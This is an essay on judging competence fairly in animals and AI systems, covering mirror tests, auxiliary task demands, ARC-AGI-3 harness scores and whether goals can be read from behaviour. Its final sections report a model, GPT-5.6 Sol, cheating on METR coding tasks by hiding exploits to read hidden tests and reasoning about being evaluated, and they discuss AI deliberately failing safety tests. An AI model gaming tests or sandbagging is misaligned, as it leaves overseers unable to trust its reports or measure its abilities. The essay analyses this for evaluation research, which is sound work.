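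People who judge animals can also commit anthropofabulation, Buckner's term for measuring others against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a critic might deny that an animal reasons because it often acts from habit, although people also often act from habit, such as when they drive to work.

Gibbons once did badly at a test in which they had to pull a string to bring food within reach. The experimenters had laid the strings on a flat surface. A gibbon's long, hooked fingers, which help it swing from branches, make it hard to pick up something thin from a flat surface. In 1967, Benjamin Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, and gibbons solved the problem.

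Elephants had a similar difficulty with sticks. Preston Foerder and colleagues (2011) hung food out of reach of three Asian elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. None used a stick to get it, but a seven-year-old male called Kandula rolled a large plastic cube under the food and stood on it. He later fetched the cube from other places, and when the researchers took it away he tried other objects. The researchers suggest that earlier tests failed because an elephant uses its trunk to find food by smell, and holding a stick interferes with this.

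Mirror tests gave a less clear result. In a study that Daniel Povinelli published in 1989, two elephants failed to recognise themselves in a mirror much smaller than an elephant. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror 2.5 metres square, which the animals could touch and look behind. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head that she could see only in the mirror. She ignored an invisible mark made with similar paint, so she was probably not responding to the smell or feel of the paint. The other two did not touch their crosses. They may not have recognised themselves, or they may not have cared about the marks, since elephants are often covered in mud.

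One success was enough to overturn the verdict on the species, but the two failures did not settle whether those two individuals had the ability. Giving successes more weight than failures is risky, because a researcher who keeps redesigning a test until some animal passes may end up testing something easier. The invisible mark therefore matters, because it made it possible for Happy to fail, as sign language did for Nim Chimpsky.

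### Fair comparisons with machines

Firestone (2020) applies this method to machines and suggests, among other things, giving them human limitations. For example, an image classifier may change its answer when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to see. People could hardly respond to a change they cannot see, so they look more reliable on this test. A fairer test would degrade the photograph to roughly what a human eye takes in before giving it to the classifier.

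People can also work under a machine's limitations. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot label a picture as noise. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had fooled classifiers and made them choose from the same labels. Their choices matched the machine's far more often than expected by chance. People can apparently detect some of what the classifier detects, so the "armadillo" that looks like noise may be less alien than it first seems.

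Firestone adds that a fair comparison may require different tasks for the two sides, as psychologists already accept with babies.

### Failures that do not show incompetence

In a paper published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers warn that a model may give right answers without the underlying capacity, but seldom ask whether a model that gives wrong answers might have it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing capacity. This assumption ignores auxiliary factors, which affect performance but are not part of the capacity being tested.

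The demands of the task may be one such factor. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) tested whether language models could distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better English requires it to make a judgement about grammar and report it. Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, and counted the model as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so some models that failed the question could still distinguish the grammatical sentence.

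Comparisons with people can go wrong if only one side gets help. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation for the task. When Andrew Lampinen (2023) put a few examples before the test sentences, models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced.

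It is harder to say what counts as auxiliary in a dispute about analogies. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees ABCD change to ABCE and has to change IJKL in the same way. Taylor Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person at such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet, so that the "next" letter depended on the new order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool such as code execution. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

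Researchers can test whether counting caused the failure, for instance by giving the model a tool that counts, but no experiment can show whether counting is auxiliary to the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell could say that applying "next" to an unfamiliar order is a large part of what they mean by a general grasp of analogy. Millière and Rathkopf propose checking whether the part of the system that causes the failure also helps to explain its successes. If it does not, the demand is auxiliary. This check helps once researchers know how the system succeeds, which they usually don't when the argument starts.

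A model may also fail because it has too little computation for the problem. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer at once, but often succeed if they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who cannot do a sum mentally but manages it on paper. The steps need not be in words. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that reasons by repeatedly updating its internal state. In one test, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars, and the model had to choose whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It preferred "jars" after a few updates and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

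The third kind of auxiliary factor is interference inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the answers it had seen. It then developed a general method, but continued to do badly on new sums until training had removed the memorised answers. In the meantime, a judge who looked only at its answers would have called the network incompetent, even though it contained a working method.

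This case best supports combining behavioural tests with mechanistic studies, which examine the computations inside a network. Without such studies, a defender could blame any failure on some auxiliary factor, and no result would count against the system. But the network was tiny and the task had exact answers. It would be much harder to find a suppressed capacity in a large language model, such as the capacity to give legal advice.

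### Successes by unfamiliar methods

Judges may also dismiss a success because of how the system achieved it. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to assume that a method unlike the human one cannot be general. Nanda's network added numbers by treating them as rotations round a circle and combining them with trigonometry. No child learns to add that way, but the method works for sums the network has never seen, and Millière and Rathkopf think that is what matters. A table of memorised sums would not count as competence at addition, because it would fail on any sum not in the table.

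Legg and Hutter would ignore the network's method and test it on more sums. This will usually lead to the same conclusion as looking inside the network, since a finite table eventually fails. Looking inside helps when evaluators can test only a small fraction of the cases that matter, because finding a general method gives them some reason to expect success in the rest.

People are the only undisputed example of a mind that thinks with language, and language models learned from what people wrote. A critic might therefore hold that human cognition is the right standard for judging these models. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start with human cognition. They use the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind", a human capacity that researchers use to decide what to look for first, without treating it as a set of conditions that every other mind must meet. They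 also want researchers to keep physical details out of the definition of a capacity. If "memory" meant a change in the connections between neurons, the definition alone would rule out memory in any silicon computer, without any experiment.

Mechanistic studies can mislead in the opposite direction. Researchers can find a pattern in a network that corresponds to a human concept even though the network makes little use of it. Someone who finds a pattern for "truth" and concludes that the model is weighing up what is true may still be anthropomorphising it. Researchers can guard against this by changing the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

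Thinking about language models in human terms seems to be growing more common. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms had become more frequent in work on these models. They examine five assumptions behind the terms, including that a model must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate it on tests designed for people. They argue that these assumptions, though often useful, may hold back the development of language models, and they describe alternatives to each.

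Geiping's model is a counterexample to the assumption about natural language. The assumption about tests is harder to assess, because a test meant for people can be informative if evaluators know what else it requires. Using human terms also doesn't prove bias in either direction, since a researcher may write that a model "remembers" and still have a good account of what its computer stores.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

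ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well a system learns something new. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring at the March 2026 launch compared each system with the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time. For each level, it divided the person's number of actions by the system's and squared the result, up to a maximum of 1. A system that needed 20 actions where the person needed 10 would get 25 per cent, and one that needed 100 would get 1 per cent.

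All the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch, while people had solved every game. But OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Calling 100 per cent "human level" when judging a machine would therefore be a small case of anthropofabulation.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8 per cent, which puzzled its developers because it had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness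 that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided testers reported the settings and the cost.

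ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games it keeps private, and published the results on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compact long conversations.

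| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One reading of the table is that the Provider Adapter removed an obstacle. The people who set the baseline could remember their thinking from a moment earlier, while the Standard harness kept Astra from remembering much of its own. The adapter supplied no information about the games. Its best run cost about $18,800, against $26,100 for the best Standard run. When ARC Prize compared cases that both harnesses had solved, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used roughly half as much text. One would expect these savings if the model no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

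A harness can certainly add competence. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had evidently done the learning for the model. Astra's adapter worked across games it wasn't built for, so the same explanation doesn't apply.

Still, part of learning is deciding what to remember. The Standard harness leaves that to the model, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. With the adapter, OpenAI's engineering handles some of it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9 per cent score came from an assembled system. It notes that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at full effort in the Standard harness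 by 34 points. There should have been less reasoning to preserve at that setting, which suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. Compaction may have contributed more, but ARC Prize tested the two features together.

Researchers could follow Firestone's suggestion of giving people the same limits as machines by having them play with no memory of earlier moves except their written notes. This is hard to arrange with one person, but a relay of players could each make one move and pass on their notes. If ordinary people did badly, the Standard harness would look like a handicap that has little to do with the ability to learn games. If they did well, Astra's lower score would suggest a real weakness at deciding what to write down.

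By Millière and Rathkopf's criteria, the Standard harness imposes a demand because it lowers the score. That demand is auxiliary if the capacity being tested is learning an unfamiliar game with a working memory, but not if the capacity includes managing one's own notes. In the first case, I find the obstacle reading more convincing. If the agent is the model together with its harness, as van Duijn and colleagues define it, Astra's 99.9 per cent is that agent's score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8, so none of this justifies comparing Sol's score with Astra's 99.9, as many news reports did.

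With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than people on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize compared it with the median number of actions among players who completed each level. Leaving out those who gave up probably makes people look better than they were, which strengthens the result. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

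The scores do not show how Astra learned. In the notes that ARC Prize could see, the model recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, welcomed this. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that no outsider knows how robust the ability is, and that without a clearer idea of how the system works he is less confident about what it can and cannot do. The adapter adds to the problem because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Evaluators have plenty of behavioural evidence about Astra but very little of the mechanistic evidence that Millière and Rathkopf want alongside it.

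Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. Also in November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of static puzzles, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A person who did that well on the puzzles would be unlikely to do so badly at the games. Evaluators would need to vary Inkling's harness, as OpenAI did with Sol's, before concluding that it cannot learn the games.

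### Who chooses the capacity

All these corrections begin after somebody has decided what to test. Beck wanted to know whether gibbons could pull in food, and Hu and Frank wanted to know whether models could track grammar. A factor is auxiliary only in relation to a capacity that people picked, usually because people have it or care about it. Researchers could remove every unfair obstacle from their tests of language, analogy and game-playing and still never test what a system does best. Even with fair tests, the choice of what to test would be as human-centred as before. The people who choose the capacities also decide how much each one counts.

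Millière and Rathkopf can reply that an investigation can start with human categories without ending with them. They describe a cycle in which researchers use a human capacity to design a test, study the mechanism behind the results, and redefine the capacity to fit what they find. They expect that this could eventually produce new categories that explain machines' strengths and weaknesses better than human categories do. Researchers would keep a category because it predicted behaviour, whether or not it matched anything people do.

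Biologists have done something like this with bats. In the 1790s, Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still avoid obstacles. His question started from human experience, since people find their way mainly by sight. In 1938, Donald Griffin and the physicist George Pierce picked up the bats' ultrasonic cries with a detector. Griffin and Robert Galambos then flew bats through rows of hanging wires and found that the bats hit far more wires when their ears or mouths were covered. In 1944, Griffin named the ability "echolocation", which nobody in 1790 could have put on a list of abilities to test.

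The detector mattered as much as the experiments because it recorded something people could not hear. Mechanistic studies of AI systems might likewise reveal things that observers miss. Suppose the observer who can tell only odd states from even ones examined the system's internals and found that it tracked four possibilities. The observer would then have good reason to look for a missing distinction, but would need instruments that could tell the four apart.

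This reply seems right to me about capacities, and it shows that human-centred bias is not permanent, but it is less convincing about goals. Griffin could see whether a bat had missed a wire without knowing about echoes, and he could count the collisions. Researchers who found an unfamiliar mechanism serving a goal that people could not express would have nothing comparable to count. They might describe exactly what the mechanism did and still not know whether it was working.

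## Whether a system's goal can be read from its behaviour

People cannot tell whether an unfamiliar mechanism is working unless they know what it is for, and often its behaviour is their only evidence. A man who loses at chess to his young daughter may be a weak player trying to win, or a strong player trying to lose without her noticing. He could make the same moves either way, so anyone who mistakes his goal will probably misjudge his ability too.

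This problem is more serious for some views of fair judgement than for others. Someone who thinks people can judge competence against any goal has to know a system's goal before measuring its competence. Davidson and Dennett expect an interpreter to find the goal by assuming that the system mostly acts sensibly, which means granting it some competence in advance. Millière and Rathkopf need to know that a model was attempting a task before they can blame its failure on an auxiliary factor. The problem least affects those who think every measure depends on a frame, since they can treat the goal as another thing somebody has to choose.

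### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain behaviour with two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value an agent places on each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into actions, and it includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and must infer both components from them. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about AI systems that try to learn what people want, but their argument applies equally to people trying to learn an AI system's goal.

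Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction with a charging point on the left and an empty corridor on the right, and it turns left. Each row of this table explains the turn.

| Planner | Value of charging point | Value of corridor | How well the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest value | 1 | 0 | It got what it wanted |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest value | −1 | 0 | It got what it least wanted |
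| Indifferent: goes to the charging point whatever the values | 0 | 0 | It wanted nothing, so it neither succeeded nor failed |

Watching the robot at more junctions doesn't help. If someone moves the charging point to the right, the robot turns right, as all three explanations predict. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every possible situation, and even that observer cannot choose between the explanations.

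They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. The robot might therefore value only postage stamps and be very bad at finding them.

Most people would dismiss the stamp-loving robot as far-fetched and say that the simplest explanation is best. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea, known as Occam's razor, using the same measure of complexity as Legg and Hutter, the length of the shortest program. They argue as follows:

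1. Take the simplest combination of planner and reward that produces the behaviour, whatever it happens to be.
2. A program that contains this combination needs only a short extra instruction to work out the behaviour.
3. Another short instruction turns the behaviour into an explanation that nobody would accept. For example, it could specify an indifferent planner that simply produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything. It could also specify a planner that always takes the most rewarding action, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the agent does anyway.
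4. These absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation of all.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to conclude that a robot likes charging points rather than that it hates them and gets every decision wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and how to choose that language, or reference machine, is an unsolved problem.

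They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include details like these. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of it without success.

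These arguments show that the acceptable explanation is complicated, but it might still be the simplest one. If a brain works by forming wants and making plans, the shortest program for its behaviour may well describe those wants and plans. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to compute the behaviour first. Physicists face a similar difficulty, since they could "explain" everything that has ever happened with a law that lists it all, but few of them worry about this. The reversed explanation remains a problem, though, because if reversing everything takes three extra bits, Occam's razor favours the unreversed version by only 8 to 1.

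### Why a reversed goal matters less for competence

Armstrong and Mindermann want an AI system to give people what they want, so mistaking a goal for its opposite would be disastrous. The same mistake does less harm to a judgement of competence, because an agent that always picks the worst option has to distinguish the options as well as one that always picks the best. For example, a student who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test must know the material.

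The three explanations of the robot differ on what it wants, but all of them require it to be able to find charging points. Even the indifferent planner has to find one before it can follow its rule. A judge can therefore report that the robot reliably reaches charging points, wherever they are, without deciding whether it wants to.

Imperfect behaviour is harder to judge because a poor attempt at one goal may be an excellent attempt at another. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, with three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he might have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice must call or fold, and she calls.

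She may want to win money and be going by the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. If the odds are a better guide than Bob's confidence, her call was an excellent attempt to win money but a poor attempt to let Bob win.

### Assumptions about what agents are like

People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" that did not come from observation alone. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* similarly argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information must come from elsewhere.

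Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. Another is that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy, so their easy choices can help explain their difficult ones. Economists often go further and infer what people prefer from whatever they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is often acceptable, but point out that people who fail at something did not necessarily want to fail.

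Dennett might reply that if two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, there is no further fact about which is right. But *preferences as an instinctive stance* observes that his interpreter wants to predict behaviour, whereas someone who wants to satisfy an agent's preferences has to decide what they are. A judge of competence is between these two, and can ignore the difference between the rational and anti-rational robots but not the difference between a bad chess player and a kind father.

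It is less clear which normative assumptions suit machines. People can guess reasonably well at one another's mistakes because they make similar ones. They have little experience of the mistakes language models make, so they may easily take a strange mistake for a strange goal.

### Tests in changed environments

The father's friends could find out whether he is a weak player by watching him play a stranger for money. In general, if two goals would lead an agent to act the same way in one situation, researchers can look for another where the goals would lead it to act differently.

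*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions under which researchers could in principle identify an agent's goal from such experiments. The agent must see the whole environment, always do what is best for its goal, and keep the same goal in new environments. The experimenters must be able to put it in any environment they design. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions, but their experiments show that researchers can still learn a lot.

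Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and told it to move to a marked square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from having no obstacles to being a full maze. The model made more wrong moves on grids that were larger or had more obstacles, as expected of an agent with the goal of reaching the square but limited skill. The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model was probably not just following a habit such as moving towards the top right.

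In another test, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, one of two equally short routes to the goal passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

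An observer might call the model a slightly incompetent seeker of the marked square or a fairly competent seeker of squares and keys. It could collect a key whenever it needed one but ignored most of them when there was no door, so it plainly had no strong preference for keys. Either a weak preference for keys or a tendency to be distracted by them would explain why it took them more often when they lay on a shortest route. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by varying the length of the detour. If the model were weighing the value of a key against the extra distance, it should pick up fewer keys as the detour got longer. If it were merely distracted, the length of the detour might matter less than whether a key was nearby when it chose a move.

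Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate ability from motivation by measuring ability first. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, this method estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled environments, works out how well an agent with those capabilities could do on a task, and compares this with how well it does. A large gap suggests that the agent is not fully using its abilities for the task. But the estimates are reliable only if the agent was trying in the controlled environments. If the father also loses on purpose when his friends test him, they will underestimate his ability and find no gap between it and his performance.

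Another difficulty is that an agent may misunderstand a new environment. According to Arghal and colleagues, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that differences between the world and an agent's internal model of it strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals. For example, if the delivery robot's map is out of date, it may head for a wall while looking for a charging point. An observer who does not know about the map might conclude that the robot's goal is to reach the wall.

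### Evidence from inside a system

If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to tell whether she was trying to win or lose. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, so it is trying to win money. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half, so it is trying to lose. Both call in this hand, so the call alone doesn't show which version is playing.

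This works only if the variable labelled "cards" tracks the cards. In a neural network, nobody has labelled the variables, so researchers have to find out what they represent. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read information from the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map.

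A map like this can help explain a mistake. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's internal map, and the model actually uses that map, then the model probably has the expected goal but a false belief about where things are.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can find goals in general, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect goals to be easy to read from weights, but it shows less about probes that examine a network while it is running, which Arghal and colleagues used to recover useful information.

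Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend on things outside the system. A mouse might look for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. They add that people can describe any goal more or less precisely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits a system.

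Researchers can often judge the mouse's competence without knowing its exact goal. If the only food in the maze is one piece of cheese, a mouse that finds it quickly has done well under all three descriptions of its goal. Researchers need a more precise description only when their judgement depends on which goal the mouse has, and they can then usually add another kind of food to the maze and watch what the mouse does.

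### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They count a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what it does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, and they illustrate it with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. This mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has five steps:

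1. List what matters in the situation: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Propose a goal, such as a value of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Imagine a range of mice with every possible level of success at that goal, from always getting the cheese to always missing it. Each is as random as it can be at its own level of success, so that the model assumes nothing else about it.
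4. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here it is the one that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
5. Compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. The comparison uses the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually did.

The best imaginary mouse scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is about −0.50. A coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chose at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

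A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, so the measure treats a goal and its reverse as equally good explanations, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it would be hard for a mouse to do so badly by accident, and that anyone who wants to can give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The measure also has to exclude trivial goals. Otherwise, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would count as perfectly directed towards doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by requiring researchers to define goals in terms of things other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they say it would not be very informative to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes.

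Someone using the measure has to choose the right things to record and be able to try out different behaviour in the same environment. The method treats mistakes as random noise, so a mouse with a systematic bias may look as if it wants something else. The score applies only to the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may just mean that nobody measured the goal the system was pursuing.

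An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how an easy goal can look like a difficult one. An agent on a small grid could succeed by reaching any square in a target area. Enlarging the area made the task easier, so success became weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. But when their algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the evidence for the goal it found stayed strong. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it appeared to want only those. A judge who accepted this narrower goal would overestimate the agent's competence.

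Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a different method that also considers whether a system has a goal at all. They compare two explanations of how a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle may be an agent heading for one of the balloons, with occasional random slips, or a device whose next move depends on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. They give the two explanations equal odds at first, then update the odds according to how well each one predicts the moves.

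One triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36. The method still favoured an agent over a device by nearly 100,000 to 1. So a judge can recognise that a system has a goal and is pursuing it rather badly, provided the judge assumes that its mistakes are mostly random.

Another triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, and the method favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. This was reasonable when the balloons were the only possible goals, but the same list of goals would have led a judge to dismiss the circling boat in CoastRunners. Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. The method clearly classed this triangle as an agent if the model allowed agents to change goals, but otherwise rated it as more like a device.

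### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of goal can affect a real score. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the resulting time horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model can keep working. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

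METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it was discarded, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, fails two and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if evaluators discard the cheating, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the lowest rate would put its horizon below 20 hours.

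The 11.3-hour estimate is the most useful one for a customer who wants the work done within the rules. It reflects how often the model solves tasks properly, which depends on its inclination to do so as well as its ability. It may underestimate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks in the runs that METR marked as failures. According to Transformer, this estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but behind Claude Mythos.

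An evaluator who thinks the goal was to pass the test by any means will prefer the estimate of over 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The model did show some skill, since in some cases it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a task's hidden tests. But the estimate is misleading, because METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to solve it, and stealing the answer to a very long task may be quick. The estimate also depends on the bugs in METR's own test environment.

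Discarding the runs in which the model cheated could bias the estimate, depending on when it cheated. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, METR would be throwing away runs that would otherwise have failed, so 71 hours would be too high. If it cheated just as readily on tasks it could solve, the bias would be smaller. Either way, METR was left with too little data on long tasks for a precise estimate.

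METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

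These estimates do not show which goal the model was pursuing. Finding out what is in a hidden test takes several deliberate steps, so it is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt to solve the task properly. But METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol may not have had the same goal throughout the tests, just as the triangle did not when it turned from one balloon to another.

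### What would settle a disputed goal

Evaluators could learn more about GPT-5.6 Sol's goal by leaving a loophole in tasks that they know it can solve properly. If it used the loophole only when a task was too hard, its goal would seem to be to solve tasks properly when it can. If it used the loophole whenever that was quicker, it would look more like a system whose goal is only to pass. Evaluators could also state in the prompt that using the loophole counts as failure. A model that had misunderstood the task should then stop using it, but so should one that expected to get caught. To distinguish the two, evaluators would have to vary whether the model had any reason to think it was being checked. This could be difficult, because METR saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment.

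An evaluator who only wants to measure the model's ability should instead make the possible goals require the same actions. If METR could close every loophole, the model would have to solve a task to pass it. Evaluators could then measure how well it solves tasks without knowing whether it has any goal besides passing. But they can close only the loopholes they have found, and a model that is good at finding loopholes may keep finding ones they have missed.

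Arghal and colleagues warn that an AI system might deliberately fail a safety test if failing served some other purpose. Closing loopholes would not help with this. Evaluators would need a situation in which the system had a reason to do well, or evidence from inside the system that it had the right answer and gave a different one.

The best evidence that a system has a particular goal is that researchers can use that goal to predict correctly what the system will do in new situations where other plausible goals would lead to different predictions. The evidence is stronger if they make the predictions in advance, and if they can find something inside the system that represents the goal and redirect its behaviour by changing it. None of this can rule out the possibility that the system has exactly the opposite reward and a planner that works against that reward, since the behaviour would be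 the same, but people judging competence can usually accept that uncertainty.

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right goal, or at least recording the things it concerns. Researchers who have overlooked a goal can add it to their list and test again, unless they have no way to express it. In that case, they also would not know which situations to compare. The observer who sees only whether a state is odd or even, for example, cannot design an experiment to test whether a system prefers state 1 to state 3.

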